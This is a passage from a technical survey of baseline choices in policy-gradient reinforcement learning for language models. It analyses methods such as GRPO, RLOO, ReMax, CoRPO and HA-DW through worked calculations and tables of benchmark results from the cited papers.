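That rate is exactly the boundary. If the chance of picking an action other than a is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of having picked only a after t steps is (1/2) · (2/3) · (3/4) · … = 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero, so the policy eventually tries something else. If the chance of picking another action shrinks faster, as 1/t^(1+ε) for some positive ε, the policy may never try one.

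The argument about variance is simplest when each action has an exact score, because the step size can be constant. For noisy scores, the proof uses a step size proportional to π(a), which cancels the division by π(a). The gradient estimates still have unbounded variance, but the parameter changes do not.

A policy can take a long time to reach the best action. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy scores, Mei and colleagues started the policy with probability 0.88 on an action with an average score of 0.95, while the best action averaged 0.97. The policy's average score stayed near 0.95 for about eight million steps before the policy moved to the best action.

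### How far this carries over to ordinary gradients

The theorems in both papers apply to policies with a separate parameter for every action in every situation. Chung and colleagues prove their results only for bandits. Mei and colleagues extend theirs to tasks with many situations, but assume that training can start from any situation and that the algorithm uses the true state values. A language model, however, shares its parameters across all prompts, and its critic or group mean only estimates the state values.

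The other difference is the use of the natural gradient. In the two-armed bandit, the ordinary gradient is the natural one multiplied by p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as the policy commits to either arm. Chung and colleagues proved that this makes the policy converge in probability to the better arm whatever the baseline. In practice, a policy trained with a negative baseline could still stay near the worse arm for a long time. With three arms and a uniform initial policy, some runs with the low baseline had not reached the best arm by the end of training, while all runs with the other baselines had. When the initial policy gave each of the two worse arms a probability of 48.7 percent, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best arm.

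With the ordinary gradient in the four-rooms environment, baselines set a fixed distance above and below the minimum-variance baseline gave similar results. When that distance was scaled to the size of the advantages, the policy again kept more entropy with the higher baseline, but this time it earned lower returns. So the effect on entropy carries over to this environment better than the effect on the final policy.

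### Training only on wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) in effect compared an extremely low baseline with an extremely high one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using a rule to mark each one right or wrong. One version of the training updated the model only on right answers, making them more likely, and another only on wrong answers, making them less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, positive-only training has a baseline of 0 and negative-only training has a baseline of 1.

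Because a constant baseline averages out, both versions should have the same average gradient, up to a constant factor. This holds exactly only if the program updates once on each batch of fresh answers. Zhu and colleagues made several updates per batch, limited the size of each update, and divided each answer's update by its length, so their comparison is less controlled than the bandit comparison.

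The evaluation used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a right answer in 256 attempts. The comparison methods were PPO and GRPO, which learn from both right and wrong answers.

| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
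|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

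Negative-only training raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO did, although it never reinforced a right answer. It also kept pass@256 at the untrained model's level, whereas positive-only training lowered it by 5.7 points. The AIME figures are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points at pass@256.

The entropy curves follow the same pattern as in the bandits. Entropy on held-out problems fell rapidly with positive-only training and stayed close to the untrained model's level with negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. Zhu and colleagues explain that reinforcing a sampled token takes probability from every alternative, including other good ones, while penalising a token moves probability to the alternatives, mostly to those that were already likely. Negative-only training also stops changing the model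 on a problem once all the sampled answers are right.

Negative-only training relies on the model already having good alternatives. The experiments used only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. With its built-in thinking mode off, Qwen3-4B reached 94.0 percent on MATH after negative-only training, close to the 94.5 percent it scores with thinking on, while positive-only training did not improve it. However, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of negative-only updates. The last method in the table, which keeps the right answers but gives them a tenth of the weight, did not have this problem. Its multipliers of +0.1 and −1 are equivalent to a baseline of about 0.91, so performance was more stable with this high baseline than with the most extreme one, 1.

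### Whether higher entropy is better

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, warn about too much entropy as well as too little. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, a modified form of GRPO, entropy surged between steps 10 and 80, and performance later levelled off while entropy stayed high. Most of the surge came from answers with negative advantages. They also offer a proof that a higher baseline always increases the one-step change in entropy. But their proof starts from a formula that moves each answer's parameter by π(y) · A, which is the correct softmax gradient only if the advantages average to zero. The full gradient is π(y) · (A − average A), and the baseline cancels out of it. To first order, the baseline therefore cannot change the average effect of an update on entropy. Any effect must come from sampling noise, larger steps or repeated updates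 on the same answers.

Entropy can also fall while accuracy rises. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, started from a method that gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. Multiplying the +1 by √((1 − p)/p), where p is the fraction of right answers to a prompt, raised both entropy and accuracy on two Qwen models. Multiplying the −1 by √(p/(1 − p)) instead lowered entropy, and accuracy still rose. Rewarding entropy directly with a bonus raised entropy but improved accuracy less than scaling the +1 did.

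On any given prompt, their two changes imply the same baseline. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, it is 1/3 when p = 0.2 and 2/3 when p = 0.8. The changes differ only in how much weight each prompt gets. Changing the right answers' advantage favors hard prompts, and changing the wrong answers' advantage favors easy ones. The baseline's height is therefore only one influence on entropy, and a change in entropy is not enough to tell whether a baseline has helped.

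### Different baselines for different strategies

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, varied the baseline while keeping the sampling procedure the same. For each mathematics problem, the model first proposed several solution strategies. The program selected four of them and sampled eight answers with each, 32 in total. Strategies differ in how often they work, so the program shifted the baseline for each one:

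baseline = group mean + λ · (strategy mean − group mean)

If half of all answers are right, but three-quarters of those using one strategy are right, that strategy's baseline is 0.575 when λ = 0.3 and 0.425 when λ = −0.3. A positive λ, which Zhou and colleagues call Alignment, compares an answer more with others that used the same strategy. A negative λ, which they call Contrast, gives strategies that work well a low, committal baseline and strategies that work badly a high one.

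The table averages their results over four sets of competition problems. During testing, the models answered without a strategy in the prompt.

| Method | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 | Olmo3-7B-Base, pass@1 | Olmo3-7B-Base, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without strategies | 23.5 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Strategies, λ = 0 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 55.3 |
| Alignment, λ = 0.3 | 22.9 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 56.7 |
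| Contrast, λ = −0.3 | 23.3 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 57.9 |

Both shifts improved pass@16 over λ = 0, and Contrast improved it more. Much of the gain only recovered performance lost by training with strategies in the prompt, and on Olmo plain GRPO still had the best pass@1. The result also depends on the size of λ, which they varied only on Qwen. There, Contrast was no better than λ = 0 on average pass@16 at −0.5 and about three points worse at −0.7, and Alignment was worse at both 0.5 and 0.7. When they swapped the shifts between strategies at random, both methods fell below λ = 0 on all four problem sets, so the match between strategy and baseline matters, although they note that any badly set shift might do the same harm.

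Zhou and colleagues suggest that Contrast steers the model towards the better strategies. This is hard to reconcile with the proof about baselines, because the strategy is part of the prompt during training and all eight answers that use it share a baseline. Apart from a small effect of each answer's own score on the means, the shift averages out on fresh samples and gives no strategy a systematic advantage. Greater variety does not explain the gain either, since neither shifted version's entropy rose above that of the λ = 0 version on either model.

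## What a score is compared with

An experimenter can set a baseline by hand to study its effect, but a training program has to compute one from scores it can observe. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that critic-free policy gradients dominate current practice with language models. Without a critic, the baseline is a plain number, and the main choice is which scores go into it.

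The table applies several such baselines to the eight scores from the first section and shows the resulting advantages for the two answers that scored 0.7. The running averages, greedy scores and histories are assumed, and the other baselines are calculated from the eight scores.

| Baseline | Value, easy prompt | Value, hard prompt | Advantage of 0.7, easy prompt | Advantage of 0.7, hard prompt |
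|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Running average, early in training | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Running average, later | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mean of the batch | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | +0.1375 | +0.1375 |
| Score of the greedy answer | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| History of the prompt | 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.1 | +0.45 |
| Mean of the prompt's four answers | 0.825 | 0.3 | −0.125 | +0.4 |

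The first four rows treat the two answers alike because their baselines ignore the prompt.

### Running averages

The running average that Williams described costs almost nothing, since the program stores one number and moves it a fraction η of the way towards each new score:

b ← b + η · (r − b)

A running-average baseline b moves a fraction η of the way toward each new score after that score has been used. It contains only earlier scores, so it is independent of the answer under evaluation. Suppose that b is 0.4 and η is 0.1 when the policy improves, and that every answer then scores 0.8. After 13 of these answers, b is 0.698, and an answer that scored 0.7 would still have a slightly positive advantage. After one more, b is 0.709, and an answer that scored 0.7 would have a negative advantage.

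That change of sign is appropriate if the policy has improved. But 14 easy prompts in a row would raise b just as much, and a good answer to the next hard prompt would then be treated as a failure. The average also lags, so it stays below the policy's current level while scores are rising. This makes it a low, committal baseline in Chung and colleagues' sense.

Even a crude average can help when scores are never negative. *BanditSum* (2018) trains a system to summarise a document by selecting sentences from it. The reward is ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE scores are always positive, so without a baseline, training makes even poor summaries more likely. *BanditSum* lists the long-term average reward as one possible baseline, but uses a greedy baseline instead.

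### The batch mean

The mean of the current batch requires no record of past scores and doesn't lag behind changes in the policy. It includes each answer's own score, which shrinks the advantage, but the effect is negligible in a batch of thousands.

The batch mean is a weak baseline because it averages scores across prompts of different difficulty. In the example, all four answers to the easy prompt have positive advantages, and three of the four answers to the hard prompt have negative ones. The gap between the two prompts' averages accounts for 69 percent of the squared deviations from the batch mean. The remaining 31 percent comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, and only those differences contribute to the average gradient. The gap between prompts adds noise, which a separate baseline for each prompt would remove.

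An experiment in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) comes close to isolating this effect. The method subtracts a per-prompt estimate from each score, then subtracts the batch mean of the results and divides by the batch's standard deviation. When Xu and Ding dropped the per-prompt estimate and kept the other two steps, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell sharply.

### The greedy answer

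A third source of baselines is the model's own best guess. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) had a model write two captions for each image, one by sampling and one by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every position and so approximates the most likely caption. The greedy caption's score was the baseline, so training made a sampled caption more likely only if it scored higher than the caption the model would have produced in use. This baseline depends on the image and the current parameters but not on the sampled caption, so it satisfies Williams's condition.

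The greedy baseline requires one extra generation and one extra grading per prompt. Rennie and colleagues compared it with REINFORCE alone and with a learned baseline, using four random seeds for each. They graded captions with CIDEr, which compares each caption with several written by people. REINFORCE alone reached 110.4, the learned baseline 113.2 and the greedy baseline 113.8. Most of the gain over REINFORCE alone therefore came from having a reasonable baseline at all.

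Of the two, the greedy baseline had lower gradient variance for most of training but much higher variance in the first epoch, when most sampled captions scored far below the greedy one and the baseline was therefore much too high. A variant computes a separate baseline for each word by completing the caption greedily from the words sampled so far. It needs many more generations and gave no significant further gain.

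*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) sampled five captions per image and compared each caption's score with the mean score of the other four, instead of with the score of a greedily decoded caption. This removed the need to generate a greedy caption and gave a higher CIDEr on all four model architectures.

| Captioning model | Greedy baseline | Mean of the other four captions |
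|---|---|---|
| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

In longer training runs on UpDown from five starting models, the gap narrowed (127.9 against 127.3), but the mean still scored higher all five times. When Luo used a single sampled caption as the baseline, CIDEr on UpDown was 122.1, slightly worse than with the greedy caption.

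A short calculation makes sense of this order. Let σ² be the variance of the scores for one prompt and d the gap between the greedy score and the state value, and suppose that squared gradient norms are about equal for all answers. The noise in the gradient is then roughly proportional to the average squared advantage, which is

- σ² + d² with the greedy score as baseline,
- 2σ² with the score of one other sampled answer,
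- 1.25σ² with the mean of four others.

The greedy score is a better baseline than a single sample if d is less than σ, and better than the mean of four if d is less than σ/2. Taking the four-answer means as the state values gives a d of 0.43σ for the hard prompt and 0.90σ for the easy one. The greedy score would be the best of the three baselines on the hard prompt and second to the mean of four on the easy one.

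The greedy answer's score works less well as a baseline when grading is right-or-wrong, because it is either 0 or 1 even if the policy solves the problem 60 percent of the time. If the greedy answer is right, only wrong samples change the policy, and if it is wrong, only right ones do. Training therefore switches between these two extremes, which Zhu and colleagues compared, based on one answer per problem.

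Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the greedy baseline in *ReMax* to training language models on human preferences, where a reward model scores the responses. Subtracting one of the reward model's scores from another also cancels any arbitrary offset in its scale. In their tests on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, REINFORCE without a baseline did not raise the reward effectively, and its gradients were much noisier than with the greedy baseline. They stopped using REINFORCE without a baseline when they moved to larger models.

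The ReMax paper also compares its method with PPO, whose critic is typically as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it. Removing the critic cut GPU memory by about half and made training Llama2-7B 2.1 times as fast. With GPT-4 as judge, ReMax's answers had a 63.6 percent win rate against PPO's. But ReMax also drops PPO's limit on the size of each update and several hard-to-tune settings, so the win rate doesn't measure the effect of the baseline alone.

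### A history for each prompt

A training set usually comes round more than once, so the program can remember how the policy did on each prompt. Xu and Ding keep an estimate v of the policy's success rate on every prompt and sample only one answer per prompt at each step. They store v as two weighted counts, α for successes and β for failures, with v = α / (α + β). A new score r of 0 or 1 changes them to

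α ← ρ · α + r  and  β ← ρ · β + (1 − r)

The factor ρ discounts old evidence. It falls as the policy moves away from the version that last answered the prompt, but stays between 0.875 and 0.96, so the memory covers roughly the last 8 to 25 answers.

Suppose α is 6 and β is 2, so v is 0.75, and the policy gives a wrong answer. The advantage is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. With ρ at 0.875, α becomes 5.25 and β becomes 2.75, and v drops to about 0.66 for the next visit. The program computes the advantage before it updates v, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer being scored.

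In their experiments, this baseline cut the variance of the advantages by nearly half relative to raw scores. They then trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with Python and compared the method with GRPO on five competition sets, taking 32 answers per problem. The majority answer was right 63.8 percent of the time with the method and 60.4 percent with GRPO. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 56.0 percent for the method and 55.7 percent for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on two of the five sets. The baseline alone doesn't account for the difference in majority votes, because the method also favours prompts with success rates near one half and scales the advantages differently.

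A baseline built from a prompt's past scores needs some scores to start from. Xu and Ding sampled eight answers to every training prompt before training began, and they suggest spreading this computation over several experiments. Without this step, performance dipped early and never fully caught up. Past scores can also go out of date. Their method outperformed A*-PO, which estimates each prompt's baseline once and never updates it, although A*-PO also trains on a different objective. Past scores don't help with a prompt that the policy will see only once.

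Xu and Ding's history is useful when there are no other scores to average. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) describes a method in which one training stage uses a single selected segment of reasoning per problem, so there is no group mean to subtract. The program uses the history in that stage but skips the eight initial answers. It starts from a default such as zero and replaces that value with the first score, so a prompt's first answer has no informative baseline.

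### Sign, average gradient and ranking

In the table, the advantage of the easy prompt's 0.7 answer ranges from +0.7 to −0.2 depending on the baseline, so the choice of baseline can change the sign of a single update. It does not change the average gradient, as long as the baseline is independent of the answer.

To see how both can be true, suppose that the easy prompt's four answers are the only possible ones, and that a softmax policy picks each a quarter of the time. With a baseline of zero, sampling the 0.7 answer raises its parameter by 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, in units of the learning rate. Sampling the 0.8 answer lowers that parameter by 0.2, and sampling either 0.9 answer lowers it by 0.225, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely. The average of the four changes is −0.03125. With a baseline of 0.9, sampling the 0.7 answer lowers its parameter by 0.15, sampling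 the 0.8 answer raises it by 0.025, and sampling either 0.9 answer doesn't change it. The average is again −0.03125. The 0.7 answer's parameter falls on average with either baseline because its score is below the policy's average of 0.825.

When all the answers to a prompt share a baseline, it doesn't affect their ranking. An answer that scores 0.9 stays 0.2 ahead of one that scores 0.7 whatever the program subtracts from both. The baseline changes only comparisons between answers to different prompts.

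Filtering at a fixed threshold loses part of the ranking and changes the average gradient. Suppose the program keeps every answer that scores at least 0.6, discards the rest, and makes all the kept answers more likely by the same rule. It keeps all four answers to the easy prompt and one answer to the hard prompt. The 0.7 and the 0.9 now count equally, and the average gradient increases the probability of scoring at least 0.6 rather than the average score. If the four easy answers are the only possible ones, that probability is already 1 for the easy prompt and its gradient is zero, so those four answers contribute only noise.

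A baseline of 0.6 keeps all eight answers. Three have negative advantages, and an answer that scores 0.9 has three times the multiplier of one that scores 0.7. The average gradient is the same as with any other constant baseline.

### Poor answers with worse rivals

When answers to a prompt are compared with one another and all of them are bad, the least bad ones still beat the mean, and the update makes them more likely. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic flaw of GRPO whenever the grader gives partial credit.

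In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to judge pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong. The model rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, and its score depends on the right solution's rating minus the wrong one's. A clear win for the right solution scores 1 and a narrow win 0.5. A tie or a narrow loss scores −1, and a clear loss scores −2. In one example, the model rated the right solution −1 and the wrong one 1, for a score of −1. The group mean was −1.125, as it would be with seven scores of −1 and one of −2, so this wrong verdict had an advantage of +0.125. In a representative batch from early in GRPO training, 18 percent of the answers were failures with positive advantages.

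Their proposal, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the baseline:

baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean)

The threshold in this task is 0, so the wrong verdict's advantage becomes −1. In the running example, a floor of 0.6 would leave the easy prompt's baseline at 0.825 and raise the hard prompt's from 0.3 to 0.6. The advantage of the hard prompt's 0.7 answer would then fall from +0.4 to +0.1.

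The floor guarantees the sign of each update, but it hardly changes the average gradient. A score of −1 is above an average of −1.125, so on average the policy shifts probability towards answers that score −1 and away from those that score −2, whether the baseline is zero, the group mean or any other constant. CoRPO's baseline depends partly on the answer being scored, because it uses the group mean. With eight answers, this affects the average gradient as if the gaps between scores shrank by at most an eighth, and it never reverses their order. Because a constant baseline doesn't change the average gradient, a fixed threshold on its own would still favour better answers among the correct ones, although Garg and colleagues reject it on the grounds that it doesn't.

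The preference for less bad failures comes from the scores. It is useful if a wrong answer with partial credit is a step towards a right one. If the partial credit is misleading, the error stays in the average gradient whichever baseline is used, and fixing it means changing the scores. For example, if every failure scored −1, no failure could score above the group mean.

This argument relies on making one update on fresh answers, without rescaling or discarding groups. Garg and colleagues made only one update per batch but discarded groups whose scores were all equal. This is harmless when the baseline is the group mean, because those advantages are zero anyway. Under CoRPO, eight answers that all scored −1 would each have an advantage of −1, so discarding them removes the penalty for the most common kind of failure.

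The floor mainly changes the course of learning. The four advantages for the hard prompt sum to zero with the group mean and to −1.2 with the floor of 0.6, so the floor moves probability towards answers the policy has not just sampled, which is the non-committal behaviour of a high baseline. Garg and colleagues accept that the group mean's errors cancel over many groups, but argue that overestimating an advantage does more harm than underestimating it because overestimation makes the policy settle too early.

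Their results modestly support this. They trained one pair of models on coding problems and another on mathematics, then tested all four models on both subjects. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0 | 61.5 |
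| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO scored about 1.5 points lower on the kind of problem it trained on and 1.5 or 0.2 points higher on the other kind. The test sets were small, with 196 coding problems and 157 math problems. On pass@16, the model trained on coding led in math by 90.1 to 88.8, a difference of about two problems.

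## Comparing answers to the same prompt

The group mean uses only several fresh answers to the same prompt, with no need for a critic, a record of past scores or a greedy answer. The best-known method based on it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper.

### One step of the group method

The program samples G answers to a prompt, subtracts the mean of their scores from each score, and gives every token of an answer the resulting advantage. If two of eight answers are right, scoring 1, and six are wrong, scoring 0, the mean is 0.25. Every token of a right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.25. (GRPO in its original form also divides these numbers by the group's standard deviation.)

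Like ReMax, GRPO avoids the memory and computation that PPO uses for a critic. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that, with one score at the end of each answer and no discounting, the group mean directly estimates the prompt's state value, so no model has to learn to predict it. The mean does not estimate the value of a half-finished answer, which a critic is trained to estimate.

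They add that GRPO goes wrong when rewards arrive at several steps, because it compares the whole return, including rewards already received, with the prompt's mean return. They call the error a bias that grows with every step. The error does bias the advantage estimate, but the earlier rewards and the other answers' scores don't depend on the next action, so they average out of the gradient and only add noise.

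The method spread after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1's post-training took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what many models of the time needed. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, since R1 differed from those models in many other ways.

### The leave-one-out baseline

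The obvious way to meet Williams's condition, and so keep the average gradient exact, is to leave the answer's own score out of the mean:

b_i = (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ_(j≠i) r_j

Han and Hu trace this baseline, called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to Kool and colleagues (2019). Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to training language models on human preferences in 2024.

This changes the advantages only by a constant factor, because the group mean m is a weighted average of the answer's own score and the leave-one-out baseline:

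m = (1/G) · r_i + ((G − 1)/G) · b_i

Subtracting both sides from r_i gives

r_i − m = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − b_i)

On the hard prompt from the first section, the other three answers average 0.167, so the answer that scored 0.7 has a leave-one-out advantage of 0.533. Its advantage against the group mean is 0.4, which is three quarters of that. This factor matters only if the program uses groups of different sizes, because using the group mean shrinks the gradient by half in a group of two but by only an eighth in a group of eight.

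Writing g_i for the log-probability gradient of answer i, one can also arrange the leave-one-out estimate as a sum over pairs of answers:

(1 / (G(G − 1))) · Σ_(i<j) (r_i − r_j) · (g_i − g_j)

This is the usual sample estimate of the covariance between scores and gradients. Statisticians call an average over all pairs a U-statistic, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues use the theory of such averages to ask how much is lost by not knowing the state value. The estimate splits into two parts. One is exactly what the program would have computed with the true state value as its baseline, and the other is extra noise that shrinks faster as the group grows. If squared gradient norms are about equal, the extra noise is roughly 1/(G − 1) of the original, or a seventh for a group of eight. So a perfect critic that saw only the prompt would have little to add. (The state value is still not the minimum-variance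 baseline in general, although Mishra and colleagues say it is.)

### What right-or-wrong scores leave open

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists more than twenty ways to turn a group's scores into advantages. When every score is 0 or 1, these methods are much more alike than they look from their formulas.

Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt, g_right the average log-probability gradient of its right answers and g_wrong that of its wrong ones. Log-probability gradients average to zero, so

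p · g_right + (1 − p) · g_wrong = 0

The two averages therefore point in exactly opposite directions, and the gradient of the success rate, p · g_right, lies on the same line. Any method that computes advantages from the group's scores alone, and on balance favours right answers over wrong ones, moves the policy along that line. For a single update on fresh answers, without dividing by their length, such methods can differ on average only in the size of their step for each prompt. I call this size, relative to the true gradient, the prompt's weight. It is 1 for every prompt with the leave-one-out baseline and (G − 1)/G with the group mean.

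Decugis and colleagues note that, with the group mean as the baseline, right and wrong answers each carry a total weight proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest for prompts that the policy solves half the time. The true gradient, p(1 − p) · (g_right − g_wrong), contains the same factor whatever the baseline, so this weighting is not specific to GRPO.

### Tied groups

If all the answers in a group have the same score, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. With right-or-wrong scores, the probability of a tie is

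p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

Ties waste computation but don't bias the gradient. The leave-one-out estimate is unbiased when tied groups are included as zeros, so the average over untied groups alone is larger than the true gradient. With a success probability of p = 0.1 and G = 8 answers per group, 57 percent of groups are untied, and their average update is 1/0.57 ≈ 1.76 times the true gradient.

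He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, report tie rates of 28 to 45 percent when Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters train on mathematics. They describe this as a share of training batches, but their definition counts groups. Across 245 training configurations, the tie rate early in training explained 62 percent of the variation in final accuracy. The early tie rate is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is weak evidence that ties cause poor results, because the configurations differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, each of which affects both the tie rate and accuracy.

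Ties can also become more common as training succeeds. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) tracked groups of attempts by agents that operate phone apps. Before training, the groups varied widely in the mean and spread of their scores. Afterwards, many had almost no spread, especially those with a mean score near 1.

DAPO handles tied groups with dynamic sampling. As *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes it, the program detects these groups and samples again, so that every group in the batch provides a learning signal. How this affects the balance between prompts depends on where the replacements come from. If the program draws new prompts, the balance stays the same and only the average step gets larger. For example, a prompt with p = 0.1 passes the filter 57 percent of the time and has 1.76 times the usual effect when it does, so the two factors cancel. If the program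 instead retries the same prompt until the tie breaks, that prompt's weight rises to 1.76, or to about 13 at p = 0.01. In both cases the program spends compute on answers that it discards.

Other methods try to learn from the tied groups. RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* mentions, builds advantages from the policy's entropy at each token. Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), from He et al., adds invented scores to the group when the share of tied groups in a batch passes a moving threshold. These scores are above 0 if all the real answers were wrong and below 1 if all were right, and they are used only to compute the group's mean and standard deviation.

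Suppose the program adds six invented scores to a tied group of eight. Under He et al.'s formula, each real answer then gets an advantage of −0.73 if all eight were wrong and +0.73 if all were right. A wrong answer in a GRPO group of eight with two right answers gets −0.58, so the policy is pushed away from a wrong answer harder when all the answers are wrong. He et al. acknowledge that the method biases the gradient. With right-or-wrong scores, the bias can't change the direction of a prompt's average update, but it gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

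AVSPO reportedly cut the rate of ties to between 11 and 18 percent and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over GRPO. The accuracy gain is more informative, since adding unequal scores to a group always breaks a tie. The training set had only 500 problems, all of intermediate difficulty.

### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026), whose title seems to contradict the algebra above, considers only untied groups because the others contribute nothing. It proves that, within untied groups, the estimated advantage is on average too low if p is below 1/2, too high if p is above 1/2, and correct if p is 1/2.

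This happens because discarding the all-wrong groups of a hard prompt leaves groups that did unusually well. With a success rate of p = 0.1 and a group size of G = 8, untied groups have an average success rate of 17.6 percent, so their baseline is 0.076 too high on average. If p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every untied group, because each contains at least one right answer. Yang and colleagues state as a corollary that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit on average and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They conclude that the policy may learn too little from hard prompts and exploit easy ones too much.

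They also say plainly that the theorem concerns untied groups only, and that the group mean is unbiased when one counts all groups. The question is then whether the practical conclusion follows, and it can be checked by working out the average advantages. If an answer is right, its group is untied unless the other G − 1 answers are right too. With the leave-one-out baseline, this gives an average advantage in untied groups of

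(1 − p) / (1 − p^(G−1)) for a right answer, and −p / (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)) for a wrong one.

The group mean multiplies both by (G − 1)/G.

| p = 0.1, G = 8, untied groups | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| Average with the group mean | 0.788 | −0.168 |
| Average with the leave-one-out baseline | 0.900 | −0.192 |

The right answer's shortfall of 0.112 comes from the factor of 7/8, which applies to every prompt and disappears with the leave-one-out baseline. Selecting untied groups makes the penalty on wrong answers to hard prompts too large, which pushes the policy towards the right answers. With the group mean as the baseline, the average update from an untied group is 1.54 times the true gradient at p = 0.1 and 0.88 times at p = 0.5. Each untied group from a hard prompt therefore has too much influence, but the zero updates from tied groups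 cancel the excess exactly. The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to think that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation neglects hard prompts.

The proposed remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall success rate and treats a prompt as hard if its group mean is below C. It multiplies advantages by e^d for right answers to hard prompts and wrong answers to easy ones, and by e^(−d) for the rest, where d is the distance between the group mean and C. It also multiplies every advantage by a constant.

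With C at 0.5 and the constant ignored, the advantages in the group with two right answers out of eight change from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.963 and −0.195. This is the same as lowering the baseline from 0.25 to 0.17 and multiplying the resulting advantages by 1.16. For a group with six right answers, the baseline rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and the factor is again 1.16. At this value of C, the method therefore gives hard prompts and correspondingly easy ones equal weight in the average gradient, but it makes the baseline more committal for hard prompts and less committal for easy ones.

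Yang and colleagues added HA-DW to three group methods, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. The table gives average accuracy for GRPO and DAPO on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks.

| Model and method | Mathematics | Mathematics with HA-DW | Coding | Coding with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO | 46.5 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 46.8 | 49.5 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GRPO | 49.6 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
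| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 50.7 | 53.4 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 25.7 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 26.5 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 50.1 |

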